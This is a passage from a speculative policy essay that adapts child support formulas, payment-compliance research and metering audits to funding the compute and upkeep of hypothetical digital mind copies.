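Suppose the copier's income falls to $2,000 and each payer keeps the $1,000 reserve from the Melson example. If the copier must pay first, it pays its remaining $1,000 and the developer adds $400. If they split the need in proportion to their income above the reserve, the copier pays only $467 and the developer pays $933. The copy gets $1,400 either way. Before its income fell, the copier had $5,000 above its reserve. Ten copies that share hardware and cost $5,900 would take all of that, and the developer would owe the other $900.

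If a copy has to prove that the copier can't pay before asking the developer for money, it might spend months switched off. The developer could instead pay any shortfall at once and recover the money from the copier later.

Joint liability goes further by making the payers responsible for one shared debt. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 388-14A-8130*, an archived rule, does something like this for parents who are married or in a domestic partnership. It puts both incomes in one column of the worksheet, calculates a joint obligation and normally limits it to 45 per cent of the couple's net income. A similar rule would suit a copier and developer that belong to the same corporate group. If the copier lost all its income, the limit would be 45 per cent of the developer's $3,000, or $1,350, which is $50 less than the copy's basic need.

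The developer and host can pass their shares on to the copier. A developer that owes $420 a month for each copy can raise its licence fee, and a host that owes $140 can raise its rent. The copier would probably end up paying much of both amounts, despite the official division. Parents have no comparable way to bill each other for court-ordered support.

This weakens the case for fine-tuning the weights used to divide the amount. The legal division still matters when a payer goes bankrupt, when the copy was made before the rule existed, or when the copier has no contract with the developer. Charging the copier first and the developer second, with the host responsible for costs it causes, seems to handle these cases better than a split by income alone. A developer that did not want the risk could refuse to license copying to anyone without enough money or insurance.

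### Credit for compute supplied in kind

A parent who buys a child's health insurance has already provided some support, so Washington and Maine subtract the premium from what that parent owes. The premium is easy to value because the amount is on the bill. It is harder to value a night the child spends in a parent's spare bedroom, or an hour a digital copy runs on a host's own chips.

Washington gives no automatic credit for nights a child spends with the paying parent. According to Modern Family Law's *Washington Family Law Tools*, a judge considers both what that parent spends because of those nights and what the other household saves. For a copy, these two amounts can differ widely. An hour on an idle accelerator may cost the host 50 cents in electricity and other running costs, but it saves the copy from buying an hour at $2.

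The host in the example owes $250. How many hours it must supply to cover that depends on the price at which it gets credit:

| Credit per accelerator-hour | Hours supplied | Cost to the host on idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50, the running cost | 500 | $250 |
| $1.00 | 250 | $125 |
| $2.00, the market price | 125 | $62.50 |

If the host paid in cash, it would spend $250 and the copy could buy 125 hours. Credit at the market price gives the copy the same 125 hours, and the host keeps the whole saving. Credit at running cost gives the copy four times as many hours, but the host saves nothing and might prefer to pay cash. Credit at $1 an hour is better than cash for both, because the host spends half as much and the copy gets twice the hours.

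This works only if the chips would otherwise be idle. If the host could have rented out an hour for $2, it should earn the full $2. A court would therefore need the host's booking records as well as its meter readings.

The price matters much more when the host supplies all the runtime. At $2 an hour, the $2,500 budget buys 1,250 accelerator-hours, and the copier and developer pay the host $2,250 for them. If those hours would otherwise have been idle, running them costs the host $625, so it gains $1,625 a month even though the formula counts it as contributing $250. The other two payers could reasonably ask for a lower price.

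A host should also get credit only for hours the copy can use. Otherwise, a host with 1,800 idle hours could claim $3,600 of support at the market price, more than the whole basic obligation, even if the copy wanted only 700 hours. Hours on chips that can't run the copy, or at times it has not agreed to, should not count.

Some of the support has to be money. A Washington judge can't reduce a parent's payment for time spent with the child if that would leave the other household without enough money for the child's basic needs. If the copier, developer and host all contributed only accelerator-hours, the hypothetical copy would have plenty of computing time but no money for the $65 a month that its storage and environment cost.

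## Updating the amount and checking that it is paid

The price of compute can change much faster than the cost of raising a child, so an amount that is right for a copy this month may be far too low or too high a year later. US consumer prices rose by 20.7 per cent between January 2021 and January 2025, according to the Judicial Council of California. A child support order that was not adjusted over that period would still have kept more than four-fifths of its purchasing power.

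### How child support keeps up

Federal law requires states to review their child support formulas every four years, but the reviews need not lead to any change. California kept the same income ranges in its formula for more than 30 years.

Some figures change automatically between reviews. Reserves based on the federal poverty guideline, for example, rise when the government updates it each year. Automatic updating works only if the index follows the right price. From 2013, California adjusted the income limit for its low-income reduction for inflation every year, but in the year from July 2023 the limit was only $1,644 a month, while full-time work at the minimum wage paid about $2,700. Since September 2024, the limit has been set at full-time minimum-wage earnings.

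Judges and lawyers in the review's focus groups thought courts were applying the reduction less often because the limit was outdated. The limit may explain why the share of orders that qualified fell from 21 to 14 per cent between the last two reviews, but it does not explain why courts applied the reduction to only 64 per cent of qualifying orders, down from 85 per cent.

Parents can also ask for a change to their own order. If the family does not receive cash welfare, a parent can request a review every three years (Congressional Research Service, *Modification of Child Support Orders*). To have the order changed between those reviews, the parent has to show a substantial change in circumstances. A federal rule gives the state 180 days to complete the review and make any adjustment (eCFR). States may leave an order unchanged if it differs from the formula amount by less than a set dollar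 amount or percentage.

For a copy, 180 days is a long wait. If the price of compute doubled, $1,400 would cover only half of its basic need, and it would miss 1,050 hours of experience before the deadline. If the price instead halved every year, then by the end of the four-year cycle $1,400 would buy 11,200 accelerator-hours, and the basic need would cost only $87.50.

### Fixing the money or fixing the hours

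At $2 an accelerator-hour, the $2,500 award from the income-shares example buys 1,250 accelerator-hours. An order could fix the dollar amount or the number of hours. It could also guarantee the 700 accelerator-hours of the basic need, whatever they cost, and fix the remaining $1,100 in dollars. The next table compares these rules, assuming that all the money is spent on compute.

| Price per accelerator-hour | Fixed $2,500 | Fixed 1,250 accelerator-hours | 700 accelerator-hours plus $1,100 |
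|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Buys 2,500 hours | Costs $1,250 | Costs $1,800, buys 1,800 hours |
| $2 | Buys 1,250 hours | Costs $2,500 | Costs $2,500, buys 1,250 hours |
| $4 | Buys 625 hours | Costs $5,000 | Costs $3,900, buys 975 hours |

If the price of an accelerator-hour halves, a fixed sum buys the copy twice as many hours. The copy may have no use for many of the extra hours, since running nonstop at ordinary speed takes only 1,440 a month. If upkeep is set as a fixed number of hours, the payers keep the whole saving. If the price doubles, the fixed sum no longer covers the copy's basic need, while the fixed number of hours takes half of the payers' combined income.

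The mixed rule divides both gains and losses. The Melson formula does something similar if someone recalculates the basic need each month. The formula gives the invented copy $2,240 at $2 an hour, $1,645 at $1 and $3,430 at $4.

These figures assume that the payers' incomes stay the same, which is unlikely for a host. The host in the earlier example rents out 1,800 accelerator-hours a month and has costs of $2,600. At $1 an hour, it would lose $800 a month. It could still use idle chips to supply its share of the upkeep if it stayed in business.

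If the order sets the debt only in hours, the copier can also save money by paying late when prices fall. Suppose the copier misses a month's basic need of 700 accelerator-hours, and the price halves from $2 to $1 an hour before the copier pays. Making up the hours would then cost $700 instead of $1,400. If the debt were fixed at $1,400 and the price doubled, the payment would buy only half the hours the copy missed. A guideline could require late payers to pay the larger of the original sum and the current price of the missing hours.

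### Cheaper AI and cheaper upkeep

Reports that AI is getting cheaper usually measure the price of a given level of ability. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), the research group Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of doctoral-level science questions had fallen by a factor of about 40 a year. For other tests and levels of performance, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900.

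In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year for frontier models. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed roughly a factor of three per year to better algorithms.

Much of this saving comes from switching to a newer or smaller model that does the same job with less computation. A firm that only wants its accounts done can switch every year, but a copy that switched to another model's weights would arguably no longer be the same mind. The copy's upkeep costs less when chip time gets cheaper or when software runs its own computation more efficiently, but not when a cheaper model is released.

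Using the wrong index could therefore deprive a copy of most of its hours of experience. If a guideline tied the $1,400 to the price of a given ability, and that price fell tenfold in a year, the award would drop to $140. If chips still cost $2 an hour, that would pay for only 35 hours of experience a month.

Even the accelerator-hour is not a constant unit, because newer chips do more in an hour. Suppose a new chip works twice as fast as the old one and costs $3 an hour. The copy would need one chip instead of two, so 350 hours of experience would cost $1,050 instead of $1,400. An order for 700 accelerator-hours on the new chip would cost $2,100 and pay for twice the intended experience. This is another reason to state the basic need in hours of experience and convert it in the order based on the chips the copy runs on.

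The formula needs a separate price for memory, because a shortage can make memory more expensive while computation gets cheaper. The press reported shortages of memory chips in 2025 and 2026. If the invented price of working memory tripled, the copy's monthly bill at full speed would rise by only $70, but the bill for a brain emulation that needed 10,000 terabytes would rise by $700,000.

A real order would have to name a published price for suitable hardware and recalculate the award from it every month. Averaging the price over several months would give payers steadier bills, but it could leave the copy short of money. If the price jumped from $2 to $4, a three-month average would be $2.67 in the first month. The award for the basic need would then be $1,867, enough for only 233 of the 350 hours. That part of the award should follow the current price, and averaging should apply only to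 any amount above it.

### Migration, repair and other irregular costs

Some of a child's costs are too irregular for a monthly formula, so courts add them separately. California's add-ons include childcare a parent needs in order to work. Until September 2024, parents split these costs equally unless one of them asked for a different split, and many did not know they could ask. Courts now divide the costs in proportion to net income by default. They can choose another division without a parent asking, and they count only work-related childcare costs that a parent has incurred.

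The professionals in the focus groups generally liked the change. But one pointed out that if one parent reports no income, the other has to pay the whole cost.

For a copy, the nearest equivalents are moving to another host, repairing damaged data and restoring a backup. Suppose a migration costs $600. If the copier, developer and host split it equally, each would pay $200, which is a fifth of the host's income. If they split it in proportion to income, they would pay $360, $180 and $60 respectively.

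If the host caused the move by closing without notice, neither division seems fair, and the host should pay first. Routine backups, unlike a move, recur every month, so the basic need should include them.

Reimbursement works for parents who can pay a childcare bill and send in the receipt. But a copy whose host has shut down may not be running, in which case it cannot arrange its own repair. A small emergency fund, which someone other than the host is authorised to spend, would allow repairs to begin without first having to find three payers.

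### How often courts depart from the formula

California's judges departed from the guideline in 16 per cent of orders, about the same as the 15 per cent in the previous review. The Judicial Council's sample contains 1,343 new or modified orders from ten counties, filed between July 2023 and June 2024. Most came from the public child support programme, so the researchers weighted the results to make private cases count equally.

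The sample predates the September 2024 changes, and judges expected deviations to become more common. The 16 per cent may also be inaccurate, because in 14 per cent of public cases and 31 per cent of private ones the files did not show whether the judge had followed the guideline.

Before weighting, 94 per cent of the deviations were reductions. They lowered the order from $842 to $492 on average. The most common reason was the payer's basic living expenses, followed by agreements between the parents and "hardship", which the files rarely explained. Deviation rates elsewhere range from about 2 per cent in Oregon's sample to 36 per cent in Nevada's, though the studies cover different kinds of cases.

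If deviations for copies followed the same pattern, courts would mostly use their power to adjust awards to reduce them. They could still need that power, for instance when an old mind's hardware is no longer sold. Any order that leaves a copy below its basic need should state how many hours the copy will lose and who, if anyone, will supply them.

### Whether large orders go unpaid

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right* reports that in 2017, more than half of US custodial parents with child support orders received less than the full amount, and 30 per cent received nothing.

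California's payment figures differ widely between types of order. The next table covers payments from July 2024 to June 2025 on orders set or changed in the previous year.

| Type of order | Paid in full | Paid in part | Paid nothing | Average monthly order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 45% | 38% | 17% | $694 |
| Set by default | 29% | 36% | 35% | $666 |
| Based on imputed or presumed income | 15% | 26% | 59% | $684 |
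| Reduced for low income | 40% | 41% | 19% | $507 |

When the other parent does not respond or appear, a court sets an order by default, based on a presumed income of full-time earnings at the minimum wage.

These figures cover only the public programme. They also include payments of old debts, so they may overstate how much of the current support parents paid. The review's table covers 55,437 orders, but its text gives 62,710. Defaults are particularly hard to count. They make up 26 per cent of the orders in the payment table and 18 per cent of the court sample, but state officials thought the true share was closer to half.

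Orders based on imputed or presumed income are almost the same size as the average order, yet more than half of the parents under such orders paid nothing. The amount of an order is evidently not the only thing that affects whether parents pay it.

Imputed and presumed incomes also undermined an influential rule of thumb that orders should not exceed roughly a fifth of a parent's gross income. The rule was suggested by the findings of *How Do Child Support Order Amounts Affect Payments and Compliance?* (Eldred and Takayesu, 2014), which analysed 102,332 California cases. Parents paid less of what they owed, missed more months and built up more debt when the order exceeded 19 per cent of their gross income.

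Orange County Child Support Services, which had produced that study, repeated the analysis with 290,215 orders from 2010 to 2019 in *Revisiting the 19 Percent Ratio of Order to Wage Threshold* (2021). The sharp drop at 19 per cent almost disappeared, and the agency concluded that orders based on presumed or imputed income had largely caused the earlier drop. In 2017, for example, a presumed income of $1,733 often led to an order of $343, which is 19.8 per cent of that income. Such orders may well have clustered near the supposed threshold.

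Parents' income and the way the court set the order predicted payment better than the share of income owed. Parents with above-median incomes who had agreed to their orders paid more than 80 per cent of what they owed, whatever share of their income that was. Those with below-median incomes and default orders paid less than 55 per cent, even when the order was a small share of their income. The study covers only orders for one child and excludes parents with more than one open case.

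Heavy orders still cause some trouble. Hodges, Meyer and Cancian (2020), in *What Happens When the Amount of Child Support Due Is a Burden?*, followed 29,857 pairs of Wisconsin parents for three years after their first order. By comparing each pair with itself in different years, they removed the effect of fixed differences between families. An earlier report on this sample, Hodges, Meyer and Cancian (2019), in *How are Child Support Burdens Related to Child Support Payments*, gives these estimates:

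| Order as a share of the father's earnings | Share of the order paid | Months a year with at least 75% paid |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 75% | 8.1 |
| 10–19% | 71% | 7.5 |
| 20–29% | 65% | 6.8 |
| 30–49% | 58% | 6.0 |
| 50% or more | 55% | 5.8 |

The total amount paid, by contrast, was highest when orders took 20 to 29 per cent of earnings, at roughly 20 per cent above what fathers with the lightest orders paid. It fell at higher shares, and in the main model, orders that took more than half of earnings brought in less than the lightest ones. For fathers who earned less than twice the poverty line in all three years, the 2019 report found no clear gain in payments from heavier orders.

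The Wisconsin earnings records leave out self-employment, federal jobs and work in other states, and about a quarter of the fathers had little or no recorded income. The analysis controls for earnings, but it cannot fully separate the effect of a heavier order from the effects of other events in a father's life that year, such as an illness that made him miss payments.

Hodges and colleagues conclude that somewhat higher orders bring in more money, while lower ones are more likely to be paid in full and regularly. Whether an order is too high depends on which of these results the court wants. An unpaid order also creates a debt, and past-due child support in the United States had reached $114.8 billion by 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service.

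A copy that may stop running when a bill goes unpaid has a strong interest in regular payment. Suppose a copier pays $1,400 a month for eight months and nothing for the other four. The copy could run for its full 350 hours a month for eight months and then not at all for four, or it could run for 233 hours every month. The second option requires a prepaid reserve controlled by someone other than the host. Nobody has studied how companies respond to support orders, so the Wisconsin percentages are a poor guide to how much a copier or developer would pay. But the California evidence suggests using real accounts and getting the payers to take part before setting the amount.

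### What a meter can check

Child support agencies record what parents pay but generally do not check what the child receives. A copy could receive much less than the copier paid for. If the copier pays the host $1,400 and the host supplies only 500 of the 700 accelerator-hours, the copier has complied in full but the copy has received 71 per cent of its basic need. A guideline should therefore require separate records of payment and delivery, and make the host owe the missing 200 hours.

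Host records could cover much of this, though each kind has a gap:

| Requirement | What records can show | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 700 accelerator-hours | Which chips the host reserved and how busy they were | Whether those chips were running this copy |
| 350 hours of experience | How many steps the copy's program completed | Whether the host ran the same hours twice |
| No long pauses | When the program stopped and started | Stops that the host deleted from the log |
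| A usable backup | The file's size, and whether it has changed | Whether the file would restart properly |
| Free time | Which outside tasks the copy was given | Work that the host labelled as leisure |

Running the same hours twice is a form of fraud with no counterpart in child support. After running the copy through Monday, a host could restore it to its state that morning and run the day again. The meter would count two days of computing, but the copy would remember only one. To detect this, an auditor could compare the copy's saved states at the start and end of the month and ask the copy what it remembers.

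An auditor could also rerun a random part of the month from a saved state, with the same inputs, and check that the result is the same. Checking 1 per cent of the copy's 350 hours would cost $14. Small differences in how chips carry out calculations could make an honest host fail this test, so the auditor would have to allow for them. The test also raises a moral problem, because rerunning an hour of a mind's life may repeat the experience, including any pain. Testing a backup by starting it has a similar drawback, since it creates another copy that may have its own claim to upkeep.

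Meters are even less useful for judging how well the copy is doing. A copy can use the same number of accelerator-hours in a miserable month as in a happy one, so metering cannot replace inspections and a way for the copy to send messages outside the host's system. The copy's own reports are also unreliable if the host can edit its memory, so an auditor would also need earlier saved states of the copy that the host could not alter.
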